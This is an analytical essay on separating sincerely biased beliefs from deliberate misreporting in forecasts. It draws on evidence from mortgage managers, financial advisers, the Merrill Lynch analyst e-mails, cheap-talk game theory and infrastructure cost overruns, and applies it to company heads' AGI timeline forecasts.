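Someone who gives the public a false forecast can still protect their own savings, so the own-money test checks whether a person's spending and investments fit their public position. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this test to find out whether the people who turned American mortgages into securities knew that a housing crash was coming. Average house prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011.

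Cheng and his colleagues took the names of 400 mid-level mortgage managers from the guest list of an industry conference in early 2006 and traced their homes through public records. They did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, so comparing them with the managers helps to show whether the managers bought houses simply because they had money to spend. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

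In 2005 the managers bought additional homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the stock analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also less likely than either group to sell a home without replacing it. By the end of 2010, their buying and selling since 2000 had left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with. On this measure they did 2.7 percentage points worse than the stock analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although one would most suspect the sellers of knowing better.

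Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who certainly expected a crash bought houses too. John Paulson, whose hedge fund bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another well-known housing bear, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. He never lived in it and later sold it for just over $5 million.

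Anyone who judged these two men by their homes alone would conclude that they believed in the boom. So a house purchase is poor evidence of what one person believes, particularly a rich person whose other investments are much larger. The objection is weaker against a comparison of groups. Stock analysts and lawyers also like big houses, so a taste for big houses alone doesn't explain why the mortgage managers bought more of them.

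Bonuses might be the reason, since the managers' rose somewhat faster than the stock analysts'. But managers who knew the boom would end should have bought cautiously relative to their income, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. Many then sold these homes during the crash, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, though, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere. Such bets were expensive and would have only roughly tracked the value of a particular house.

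The test also reveals only the belief that the purchase depends on. The managers' home purchases show what they thought about house prices in general, not what they thought about the risky "subprime" loans in many of their products. In the Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng says that bankers may have known about problems with subprime securities but not seen the wider collapse coming. If so, the same banker could have deceived a customer about a product while being sincerely wrong about the market.

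The purchases also don't show why the managers were wrong. Their bonuses may have biased their beliefs, or the mortgage business may have attracted people who were already optimistic about house prices. Cheng and colleagues leave open the possibility that nobody could have identified the bubble from the evidence available at the time, in which case *b* could be zero.

Financial advisers allow a closer comparison between public advice and private conduct, because they can buy exactly what they tell clients to buy. Critics accuse them of recommending expensive funds to earn commissions. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) examined the accounts of 3,276 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers bought funds for themselves that charged 2.43% a year on average, slightly more than the 2.36% their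 clients paid. They put only 1.2% of their own money into cheap index funds. After all fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments.

An adviser might buy a bad fund just to be able to tell clients "I own it myself". Clients could see an adviser's account only if the adviser showed it to them, but some advisers may have done so. If advisers bought these funds to persuade clients, they should have stopped when they left the job. Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 people who stopped advising, most of whom kept their accounts, and found that they continued to buy actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type as the ones they had bought as advisers.

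Advisers with a lot of their own money at stake should also have been the least willing to buy bad funds just for show, yet they invested more like their clients than other advisers did. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios exactly. Advisers who were only pretending would have had no reason to buy worse funds than their clients did.

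Some of the advisers had been clients of the same firms before they started advising, so Linnainmaa and colleagues could also apply the earlier-record test, which checks whether someone held the same view before having the incentive. These advisers had invested in much the same way as clients, which suggests a selection effect in which people who already believe in picking funds become advisers. However, they may have been following another adviser's recommendations at the time, so their early purchases may not reflect their own views.

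Some people fail the own-money test. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson on American estate agents, who leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and get better prices for them. The agents evidently know that waiting can bring a better price but don't always advise clients to wait. Because some people fail the test, the Canadian advisers' passing it is evidence that they believe their own advice.

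### The Merrill Lynch e-mails

Private messages come closer to showing what someone believes. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, published e-mails he had subpoenaed from Merrill Lynch. According to CNN/Money (2002), he said they showed analysts "privately disparaging companies while publicly recommending their stocks".

The best-known of these analysts was Henry Blodget, who led the bank's research on internet companies. Merrill gave each share two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the next year and one for the longer term. A 1 meant "buy" and implied a rise of more than 20%, while a 5 meant "sell". Between 1999 and 2001 Blodget gave no internet company a 4 or a 5. In its *Complaint* against him, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set his dated e-mails beside his published ratings.

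The strongest example concerns GoTo.com, an internet advertising company that had given Merrill investment banking work. While the team was deciding on a first rating, a junior analyst objected to pleasing GoTo's managers at the expense of ordinary investors, saying "we are losing people money and I don't like it". On 11 January 2001 Blodget rated the shares "neutral" for the next year and "buy" for the longer term. When a large investor asked him the same day what was so interesting about GoTo except banking fees, he replied "nothin".

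Blodget later raised the rating. On 6 May he told another large investor that the share price was "overdone", but later that month Merrill published two reports recommending the shares. On 25 May GoTo's managers told Merrill that they were leaning towards another bank for their next share issue. Within hours, one of Blodget's colleagues had drafted a downgrade, which delighted Blodget. He published it on 6 June, the morning GoTo announced that other banks would handle the issue.

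If the e-mails mean what they appear to mean, Blodget deliberately misreported his views. He told a favoured client one thing and the public another, and the timing of the downgrade suggests a motive. These events are hard to explain as sincere optimism.

Some of the other examples are weaker. On 20 October 2000 Blodget called InfoSpace, another internet company, a "piece of junk" while Merrill gave it the top rating and a $100 price target. Later that morning, after a colleague reassured him about a bad news story, he wrote that he would love to reset the target to "$30 or something". The shares were trading at around $20, so even a $30 target implied a rise of about 50%, which was a "buy" on Merrill's scale. His messages plainly contradict the $100 target, but it is less clear that they contradict the rating.

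The dates of an analyst's statements also matter. On 26 April 2001, Blodget published a report on Homestore.com with a target of $35, and on 6 May he commented that its shares were overdone. The SEC's lawyers argued that the two were inconsistent, but the price had risen from $28.73 to $34.70 in between, almost reaching his target. The top rating he repeated on 10 May is much harder to defend. The lawyers also contrasted a September 2000 report on Internet Capital Group with gloomy e-mails from October, by which time he could have changed his mind.

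Blodget's messages about LifeMinders, a marketing company, suggest that a sincere mistake can turn into a false report. He first recommended the shares in September 2000 at about $23. By 4 December they had fallen to $4, and he cursed the company in an e-mail and blamed himself and his team for giving it the benefit of the doubt. He seems to have once believed in it. Yet on 21 December he repeated his original rating of "accumulate" for the next year and "buy" after that.

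Merrill at first rejected Spitzer's allegations. In a statement that Out-Law News quoted, the bank said that he had taken a limited number of e-mails out of context and that each was only one piece of "a continuous conversation". This is a fair caution about private records in general, because people exaggerate to colleagues, vent and try out opinions they later drop, and investigators pick the most damaging messages out of thousands. But in May 2002 Merrill settled with Spitzer and apologised for the e-mails, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

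The SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) gives the terms of the federal settlement that followed. Merrill agreed to pay $200 million, half of which it had already paid to state regulators. Blodget agreed to pay $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry. Both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on what Blodget believed.

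The absence of such messages is only weak evidence that analysts believe their forecasts. Analysts have known since 2002 that prosecutors may read their e-mails, so one who is lying carefully will discuss it by phone instead.

### Both distortions in the same forecast

A single forecast can contain both a biased belief and a false report. For example, an analyst might have private information that points to earnings 10 cents a share above other analysts' average forecast. The information deserves half weight, so she should expect earnings 5 cents above the average. She trusts it too much and expects 8 cents above, then adds 2 cents to please the company and publishes a forecast 10 cents above. If her information instead pointed to 10 cents below the average, she should expect 5 cents below. She would expect 8 cents below, add 2 cents again, and publish a forecast 6 cents below.

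Her first forecast is 5 cents too high and her second is 1 cent too low. The 3 cents of error from overconfidence change direction with the news, while the added 2 cents stay constant, so a statistician with enough forecasts can separate the two. Analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts show both patterns. However, an analyst who is always sincerely 2 cents too optimistic would produce the same figures, so the constant part is not necessarily a lie.

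False reports may also lead to biased beliefs. In an experiment described by Brigham Young University, its accounting professor Steve Glover and two co-authors asked more than 150 business students to forecast a company's earnings as accurately as they could. The students all had the same financial information but saw different earlier recommendations to buy or sell the shares. They said the recommendation was irrelevant, yet their forecasts leaned towards it. They had no client to flatter, so the bias was probably unintentional.

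An analyst who publishes an insincere "buy" may therefore become more optimistic about the company's earnings without noticing. This would shrink the gap between her earnings forecast and her recommendation, making the two-audience test less sensitive.

*Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) gives a more formal account of how both distortions might arise. It compares analysts' forecasts of earnings with the same analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure, a company's spending on things like buildings and equipment. Everyone checks earnings forecasts, and quickly, so errors in them can harm an analyst's career, but few people check forecasts of capital expenditure, so errors there do the analyst little harm.

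Analysts overreacted when they revised their capital expenditure forecasts and underreacted when they revised their earnings forecasts. When an analyst raised a capital expenditure forecast by $100, actual spending fell about $7 short of the new forecast on average. When an analyst raised an earnings forecast by $1 a share, actual earnings came in about 6 cents above the new forecast. The sample contains 16,687 forecasts of each kind from 2007 to 2025, made by the same analysts for the same companies on the same days.

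In the model that Banerjee and colleagues use to explain this, an analyst enjoys expecting to be right, and so is tempted to think her information is better than it is. As the formula *d* = *a*/*c* would suggest, she overrates it more when errors are cheap. She also wants to stay close to other analysts, so she publishes a blend of her own belief and the average forecast she expects from them:

published forecast = *r* × expected average + (1 − *r*) × own belief

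Suppose *r* is 0.2 and she expects the others to average $100 million. The evidence supports $105 million, but she believes $110 million. She publishes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 110, or $108 million. Her *b* is +5 and her *s* is −2, so following the crowd hides part of her bias. If she doesn't mean to mislead anyone, the *s* would not count as deliberate misreporting.

A rival explanation is that analysts have accurate beliefs but exaggerate to stand out. In that case, individual analysts would overreact, but the average of their forecasts should still move too little. Instead, the average forecast of capital expenditure moved too far. This overreaction was small and only weakly significant in the simplest analysis, but much clearer for forecasts three or more years ahead.

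The main weakness is that Banerjee and colleagues infer how much an error harms an analyst from the type of forecast, its horizon and the analyst's experience, rather than observing it directly. Capital expenditure may be harder to predict, and analysts may use cruder methods for it. The distortion in the model is also overconfidence rather than optimism, so analysts lower their forecasts too much after bad news and raise them too much after good news. In AI timelines, a bias like this would make the predicted dates shift too much with each new result, but not necessarily make them too early.

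### Why a sincere manner proves little

Most listeners have no access to personal accounts or private e-mails, so they judge sincerity by how a speaker comes across, which is unreliable. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

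With those figures, a forecaster who seems honest should hardly change a listener's mind. A sincere speaker seems truthful 61% of the time and a liar 53% of the time, so a listener who starts out 70% confident that a forecaster is sincere should become only about 73% confident if the forecaster seems truthful. People are bad at detecting lies partly because liars show few signs of lying. When DePaulo and colleagues reviewed possible signs in 2003, many of them, including avoiding eye contact, had little or no connection with lying.

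Most of these experiments used low-stakes lies told by strangers, so a close colleague might be better at telling when a chief executive is lying. But a chief executive has usually given the same answer many times and is practiced at sounding sure. Even a perfect lie detector would detect only *s*, not *b*.

### Earlier records, anonymous answers and bets

The earlier-record test is easier to apply than most, since it needs only an old interview or essay. If a forecaster gave the same date before having any stake in it, the stake can't have created the belief, though it may have stopped them from changing it. Someone hoping to join a company may also adopt its views in advance. If the date changed after the forecaster took the job, the evidence may have changed too, or the job may have given them better information.

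Another approach is to compare people's public forecasts with their anonymous ones. Suppose 50 forecasters give a median date of 2032 publicly and 2037 in an anonymous survey. If the anonymous answers are sincere, misreporting moved the public median five years earlier. A bias in what all 50 believe would remain in both medians. In practice, the public forecasters and the survey respondents are rarely the same people. Respondents may also take less care with an anonymous answer, or still distort it to influence the published average.

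Betting on a forecast they don't believe can cost forecasters money. Someone who says that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, but privately gives it a 30% chance, would lose $4,000 on average by accepting an even-odds bet of $10,000. That loss might deter a commentator but would not deter a founder who expects to raise an extra million dollars by looking confident, so the stake has to be large compared with what the forecaster gains from the claim.

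Refusing a bet is weak evidence of insincerity. The two sides may disagree about what counts as AGI, and someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may not care about winning money afterwards. A founder whose wealth already depends on AGI arriving early could sensibly bet against her own forecast as insurance. Offering a bet also carries little risk for someone who expects nobody to accept.

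| Test | What it can show | Innocent explanation that could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-audience test | At least one audience heard something the speaker did not believe | The audiences asked about different things, or the speaker changed their mind in between |
| Own-money test | The person acted as if the forecast were true, or false | They wanted a home, needed to spread their risks or had other investments nobody could see |
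| Private records | What the person told colleagues at the time of the public claim | They were joking, venting or thinking aloud, or wrote the message before or after a real change of mind |
| Earlier-record test | The belief came before the incentive | New evidence changed an honest forecaster's date, or the early view was someone else's advice |
| Anonymous versus named forecasts | How far a group shades its answers in public | Different people answered, or they took less care when anonymous |
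| Offers to bet | The person gives the claim at least the probability that the odds imply | They refused because of unclear terms, a dislike of gambling or money already at stake |
| Sincere manner | Very little | An honest speaker was nervous, or a biased one believed every word |

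## Should a listener discount sincere bias differently from deliberate bias?

A listener who only wants a more accurate date can often ignore the difference between sincere and deliberate bias. If a forecaster's dates have always been ten years too early, and neither the forecaster's incentives nor the audience has changed, the listener should add ten years to the next one. The correction is the same regardless of how much of the error is *b* (the gap between evidence and belief) and how much is *s* (the gap between belief and words).

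A fixed correction stops working when something changes one distortion but not the other. Suppose the evidence supports 2040, but a forecaster believes 2034 and says 2030. A regulator then starts fining company heads whose public forecasts contradict their private ones. The fine removes the deliberate bias, *s*, so the forecaster now honestly says 2034. A listener who still adds ten years gets 2044, which is four years too late, because the right correction is now only six years.

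Other changes cause similar mistakes:

| What changes | Forecaster believes | Forecaster says | Listener who adds ten years gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2034 | 2030 | 2040 |
| A fine stops the exaggeration | 2034 | 2034 | 2044 |
| The forecaster studies the case against early AGI and loses the bias, but still exaggerates by four years | 2040 | 2036 | 2046 |
| The forecaster speaks to a regulator and wants to sound cautious, so adds three years | 2034 | 2037 | 2047 |

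The difference also matters if the forecaster adjusts to the listener's discount. A founder who misreports deliberately and knows that investors add ten years to every date can name an earlier date to compensate, while a sincere forecaster has no reason to do this.

### How much a liar can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of communication between parties whose interests differ. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the receiver can't check the message. The sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the message is more informative when the two want similar things.

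For example, suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose the true number, while the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's choice and the number they want.

The receiver can't rely on exact messages here, because the sender can add back whatever the receiver subtracts. If the receiver took messages literally, a sender who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 from every message, the sender would say 0.7.

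A vaguer message can work. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and *x* is the boundary between them. A receiver who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of the low range, *x*/2, and one who hears "high" should choose (1 + *x*)/2. For the sender to have no reason to lie, a sender who knows that the truth is exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two words. This sender wants the receiver to choose *x* + 0.1, which must therefore be halfway between the receiver's two choices:

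*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = 0.25 + *x*/2

So *x* is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who knows the truth is 0.25 wants the receiver to choose 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the sender truthfully says "low".

The sender can't convey anything more precise. With more than two ranges, the same condition makes each range 0.4 longer than the one below it, so three ranges would take up more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8, or 1.2, on a scale of length 1. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning, and in the most informative one the receiver learns only whether the truth lies below or above 0.3. If the sender's bias were 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit, and the receiver would learn nothing.

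Applied to AI timelines, 0 means AGI in 2060 and 1 means AGI in 2030. The sender is a founder who knows what date the evidence supports and wants investors to act on a date three years earlier. The founder can credibly tell them only whether the date falls before or after 2051. The investors' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 5.3 years, compared with 8.7 years if they hear nothing.

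Now suppose the founder sincerely believes a date that is three years too early and says so. Investors who know about the bias can add three years and get the exact date. So for the same three-year bias, a sincere speaker can convey far more information than a strategic one.

A listener can correct for sincere bias by subtracting it only if the bias is a known, constant shift. Suppose a founder accepts good news and ignores bad news. He says 2035 when the evidence supports 2035 and 2040 when it supports 2040, but he still says 2040 when it supports 2050. An investor who hears "2040" can't tell whether the evidence supports 2040 or 2050. If the two are equally likely, the best guess is 2045, which is five years wrong either way. Making the founder more honest wouldn't help, because he believes 2040 in both cases. The investor would have to look at the evidence or ask someone else.

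### When lying has a price

In practice, people often have reasons not to lie. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties after an audit, the time it takes to falsify figures, and people's dislike of lying. He added such deterrents to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that speakers exaggerate and listeners allow for it, so on average nobody is fooled. But speakers can't safely stop exaggerating, because a listener who expects exaggeration will also discount a truthful report.

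A simple version shows how large the exaggeration will be. Let *g* be the number of years by which the speaker wants to move the listener's belief, *e* the number of years by which the speaker exaggerates, and *k* the cost of lying. Suppose there is no limit on what date a speaker can give, and the costs of a wrong decision and of a lie both grow with the square of the error. The listener corrects for the exaggeration and ends up *g* years from where the speaker wants them. One more year of exaggeration therefore gains the speaker an amount proportional to *g* and costs an amount proportional to *k*·*e*. The speaker stops where these are equal, so

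*e* = *g*/*k*

With *g* at 4 and *k* at 1, a speaker who believes 2034 says 2030, and a listener who understands the situation adds four years to recover the speaker's belief. If *k*, the penalty for lying, doubles, the speaker says 2032 and the listener should add only two years. A stricter penalty should therefore make listeners less suspicious. If only one founder is unusually honest and listeners don't know it, they will add four years to her 2034 and wrongly conclude that she believes 2038.

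When a scale has a limit, the boldest claims are the least informative. Kartik found that however much speakers lose by lying, some at the top of the scale make the same claim because they can't go any higher. If "AGI next year" is the boldest thing a founder can say, founders with quite different beliefs may all say it. A listener may learn more from comparing a founder who says 2031 with one who says 2034.

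Gullible listeners can also restrain a speaker from exaggerating wildly, because people who take every word literally could be pushed further than the speaker wants. For example, a founder who wants investors to hurry may not want job applicants to conclude that the work will be finished before they arrive.

### Advisers who disagree in good faith

A sincere adviser can still mislead by leaving things out. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studies advisers who want the same outcome as the person they advise but start with a different opinion about the facts. These advisers can look for evidence and hide what they find, but they can't falsify it. The paper then compares them with advisers who want a different outcome.

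When evidence arrives, the adviser and the listener each combine it with what they already thought. If *w* is the weight they both give the evidence, from 0 to 1, the gap between the decisions they prefer becomes

remaining gap = (1 − *w*) × difference of opinion + difference of interest

Better evidence can settle an honest disagreement between an adviser and a listener, but not a conflict of interest. Suppose the adviser expects AGI ten years earlier than the listener does. If new evidence deserves half the weight in each person's estimate, the gap falls to five years, and if it deserves 90% of the weight, the gap falls to one. But if they agree about the facts and the adviser gains when the listener acts on a date ten years earlier than the one they both expect, better evidence doesn't reduce that ten-year gap.

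The formula describes people who weigh evidence properly. Someone with a motivated belief may give unwelcome evidence too little weight, in which case the disagreement will shrink more slowly than the formula implies.

Both kinds of adviser hide evidence that would move the listener to a moderately later date but reveal evidence for a much later one, and if the remaining gap is the same, they hide exactly the same evidence. Suppose the gap is three years, so the adviser wants the listener to act on a date three years earlier than the listener would choose after seeing the evidence. A listener who hears nothing will act on 2042. If the evidence would move the listener to 2046, the adviser prefers 2043. Silence misses that date by one year and disclosure misses it by three, so the adviser stays silent. If the evidence would move the listener to 2050, the adviser prefers 2047. Silence then misses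 by five years and disclosure still misses by three, so the adviser reveals the evidence.

A listener who suspects that an adviser is withholding unwelcome facts should treat silence as mildly bad news. Sincerity alone is little reason to trust an adviser to volunteer them.

The two kinds of adviser differ more in how hard they look for evidence. An adviser with a different opinion expects the evidence to prove them right and persuade the listener, so they work harder to find it. An adviser who differs only in interest doesn't expect this. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should prefer an adviser who disagrees at least slightly to one who agrees completely, because the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the harm from the small amount of evidence the adviser hides.

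For AI forecasts, this suggests that a company head who pays for a serious independent test of an early AGI timeline is more likely to believe that timeline. One who privately expects AGI much later than investors do may prefer not to run the test.

### When the listener can't tell who is honest

Usually a listener doesn't know whether a particular forecaster is biased. Suppose an investor thinks that half of all forecasters report the date the evidence supports and the other half give a date ten years too early. Before hearing a forecast, she thinks the evidence is three times as likely to support 2040 as 2030. If someone then says 2030, either an honest forecaster has evidence for 2030 or a biased one has evidence for 2040. The second possibility is three times as likely, so her best estimate is 2037.5, which is 7.5 years later than the forecast.

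If a forecaster says 2050 instead, and the listener thinks the evidence is half as likely to support 2060 as 2050, the chance that the forecaster is biased is only one in three, so she adds about 3.3 years. The bolder claim gets the larger discount because it is more likely to come from a biased forecaster.

So far it doesn't matter whether the biased half are lying or mistaken. As long as their bias is always ten years, she should never add more than ten. But Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, points out that a strategic forecaster will expect the discount and exaggerate more to offset it, so the investor has to discount bold claims even more heavily. In his model, past a certain point, a more optimistic forecast has no further effect on the investor.

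Blanes i Vidal tested this on almost 1.2 million earnings forecasts that stock analysts made between 1993 and 2001. He compared each forecast with the consensus, the average of other analysts' latest forecasts. When an analyst forecast 10 cents a share above the consensus instead of matching it, the company's earnings were only about 2 cents higher on average, but when an analyst forecast 10 cents below, they were about 13 cents lower. Investors seemed to understand this, as the share price rose by 0.15% on the day of the optimistic forecast and fell by 0.7% on the day of the pessimistic one.

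Investors discounted good news from analysts who had often been too optimistic about the company. If an analyst had rarely been too optimistic, a forecast 10 cents above the consensus raised the share price by 0.27%. The same forecast from one of the analysts who had been too optimistic most often raised it by only 0.02%. Investors reacted to pessimistic forecasts in much the same way whatever the analyst's record.

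These results are hard to explain if every analyst has the same constant sincere bias, because investors would then subtract the same amount from every forecast. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of sincere bias, since analysts who honestly trust good news too much would also be furthest from the truth when they are most optimistic. The model doesn't explain why earnings fell even further than the pessimistic forecasts implied.

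If a company raises money by promising AGI soon, a listener should discount a late date from its chief executive less than an early one, whether the bias is sincere or deliberate. But the listener has to know whether an early or a late date suits the speaker on that occasion, since the same chief executive may want to sound cautious in front of a regulator.

### Bets, agreement and new evidence

A forecaster's bets and investments are evidence about deliberate misreporting (*s*), not about bias in her beliefs (*b*). Suppose a founder says AGI will arrive in 2030, and a listener assumes that she really believes 2034 and that her beliefs are six years too early. The listener's estimate is then 2040. If the founder puts her life savings into a plan that makes sense only if AGI arrives by 2030, the listener should accept that she believes 2030. But the listener should still add six years for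 the bias in her beliefs, which gives 2036. The mortgage managers who bought houses near the top of the American housing boom were probably sincere too, and they lost money.

A sincere founder may even be a riskier business partner than a lying one. A liar whose private estimate is 2040 may quietly keep enough cash to last until then, which a sincere founder has no reason to do.

Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence if they share incentives. Suppose these incentives shift every company head's forecast in the same direction by an unknown amount, typically six years, and each person also makes an independent error, typically of five years. A single forecast will then typically be off by 7.8 years. Averaging 20 of them reduces the typical error only to 6.1 years, because the individual errors mostly cancel but the shared bias remains. Adding one outsider whose errors are as large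 as a single insider's, but unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to about 4.8 years if the listener weights the forecasts properly.

It helps to know whether a shared bias is a lie, because a lie can be exposed. If 20 company heads were all exaggerating, some would probably have told colleagues what they really thought, and a former employee might reveal it. If they all sincerely believed the same wrong date, there would be nothing to reveal. The absence of leaks is therefore some evidence that they are sincere, but almost no evidence about whether they are right.

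New evidence should affect believers and liars differently. Suppose an AI company's important training run disappoints in March and the company finishes raising money in June. A chief executive who believed their 2030 forecast should push it back in March, while one who said 2030 only to attract investors has more reason to wait until June.

This test can give the wrong answer, because a liar who worries about looking foolish will also respond to a public disappointment, while a motivated believer may spend months explaining it away. The comparison is most useful when the evidence is strong but known only inside the company, because then a liar is under no outside pressure to respond to it. But outsiders usually learn about such evidence too late to use it.

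### Delusion and deception in large projects

People who plan railways, tunnels and concert halls have faced the same problem for decades. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) report that 44 urban rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast and carried about half the expected passengers. Besides bad luck, they attribute such errors mainly to "delusion", which is honest over-optimism, and "deception", which is deliberate misrepresentation to get a project approved. Delusion corresponds roughly to *b* and deception to *s*, although delusion also includes mental shortcuts unrelated to what the planner wants.

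Anchoring is one such shortcut, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. In one experiment, property agents valued a house after seeing an asking price that the researchers had secretly changed by up to 11%. The changed price affected their valuations, though they denied it. A planner who starts from an optimistic budget can make a similar mistake without any incentive to do so.

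Flyvbjerg and his co-authors expect delusion where forecasters get little clear feedback, and deception where forecasters gain from misleading the people they report to:

| | Forecaster gains little from misleading | Forecaster gains from misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Little of either: weather forecasts | Mostly deception: release dates for computer games |
| Rare or unclear feedback | Mostly delusion: owners of small new businesses | Both: urban railways, first-of-a-kind chemical plants |

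The business owners mostly risk their own money, so they have little reason to deceive anyone. Yet a third of them think they are certain to succeed, when more than 80% of such businesses fail. Computer game companies, by contrast, release many titles and have plenty of chances to learn how long development takes. They still announce release dates they will miss, because an early date can discourage customers from buying a rival's game.

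AGI forecasts by company heads seem similar to the forecasts for urban railways. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can learn from earlier arrivals, and forecasting an early date can bring in money long before anyone can check the forecast. Forecasts of next year's AI models are more like those for computer games, because forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

Comparing railways with roads gives some evidence for this scheme. Cost overruns on rail projects are about twice as large as on road projects. Rail planners also forecast about twice as many passengers as actually turn up, while road traffic forecasts show no such bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that rail projects usually compete with one another for government grants, whereas road agencies tend to receive a block of money that they divide up themselves. In a study of 234 projects, people named deliberately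 slanted forecasts as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

However, governments also build roads more often, so road planners have more chances to learn. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from deception and how much from delusion. The answers about slanted forecasts help, but people may be reluctant to admit to deception, or eager to blame someone else for it.

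### Different remedies

To reduce deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend making promoters pay when their forecasts fail. For example, Britain's Department for Transport proposed that local authorities cover at least 10% of the cost of a large scheme, or 25% for light rail, and much of any overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest independent reviews, rewards for realistic forecasts and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. They prefer that private investors supply at least a third of the money without a government guarantee.

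These measures work less well against delusion. A sincere optimist will accept liability for an overrun they don't expect. Higher stakes may make them check their forecast more carefully, but a penalty for saying something they don't believe will have no effect. Private investment is also a limited safeguard, as the Channel Tunnel shows. In 1987 Eurotunnel told investors that a 10% allowance for unforeseen costs would be reasonable. The investors had a strong reason to check the figures, but they still bought the shares, and the tunnel then cost twice the forecast.

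Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the "outside view" as a remedy for delusion, which means setting aside the project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out. When promoters of a second tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at £255 million plus 25% for contingencies, reviewers compared the project with 46 other rail projects. They concluded that even £357 million would leave a 50% chance of going over budget, and that reducing that chance to 20% would take £400 million.

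The outside view also protects against deception, because it replaces the promoter's figures with the real results of other projects. The listener doesn't have to decide whether the promoter is lying. But someone has to choose which projects count as similar, and it shouldn't be a promoter with something to gain. That choice is especially hard for AGI, because a forecaster could compare it with earlier predictions about AI, earlier inventions or earlier promises by technology companies, and get a different date each time.

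A rule requiring a company head's public AGI forecasts to match their internal ones would reduce *s*. Asking them to write out the case for a much later date is more likely to reduce *b*, since students in a bargaining experiment became less biased when they listed the weaknesses in their own case. If listeners don't know which distortion they face, an estimate from someone with different incentives is a better safeguard than either measure.

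### Do the project data support the distinction?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui reject this explanation of cost overruns. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), they attack the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues that much of this work builds on. They call the choice between delusion and deception a false dichotomy and say there is no evidence that either causes overruns. In their view, costs rise mainly because projects are complex and plans change after approval. They would also measure overruns from the budget at the time of the contract rather than at the decision to build, which usually makes overruns look smaller.

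Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that they had always described delusion and deception as complementary. They defend using the budget at the decision to build as the baseline, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had good information. They agree that plans change, but say planners should allow for this. Their main argument is that honest, random errors would produce about as many underruns as overruns, while 86% of the projects in their data went over budget. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) answer in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the over-optimism explanation rests on "methodological artifacts".

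The charge of a false dichotomy is weak, since one forecast can contain both distortions. But one-sided errors are weaker evidence of bias than the reply suggests. Suppose two railways will each cost £100 million, and honest planners making random errors estimate one at £80 million and the other at £120 million. The government funds the one that looks cheaper, which then runs 25% over budget. If governments often choose this way, most of the projects they build will overrun even though no planner was biased or lied. This selection effect should be strongest where projects compete for grants, as railways do, so it may explain part of the difference between railways and roads.

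Even if planners are biased, overruns can't show whether they believed their figures, because delusion and deception both make cost estimates too low. The best evidence of deception is what planners have admitted. In interviews by the transport researcher Martin Wachs, which the reply quotes, one planner described repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and lowering cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. Such interviews show that some planners deceived the people who paid for their projects, but not how many did. They also can't be used to measure delusion, because planners can't report a bias they never noticed.

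## Is a motivated forecast a lie, and is its author to blame?

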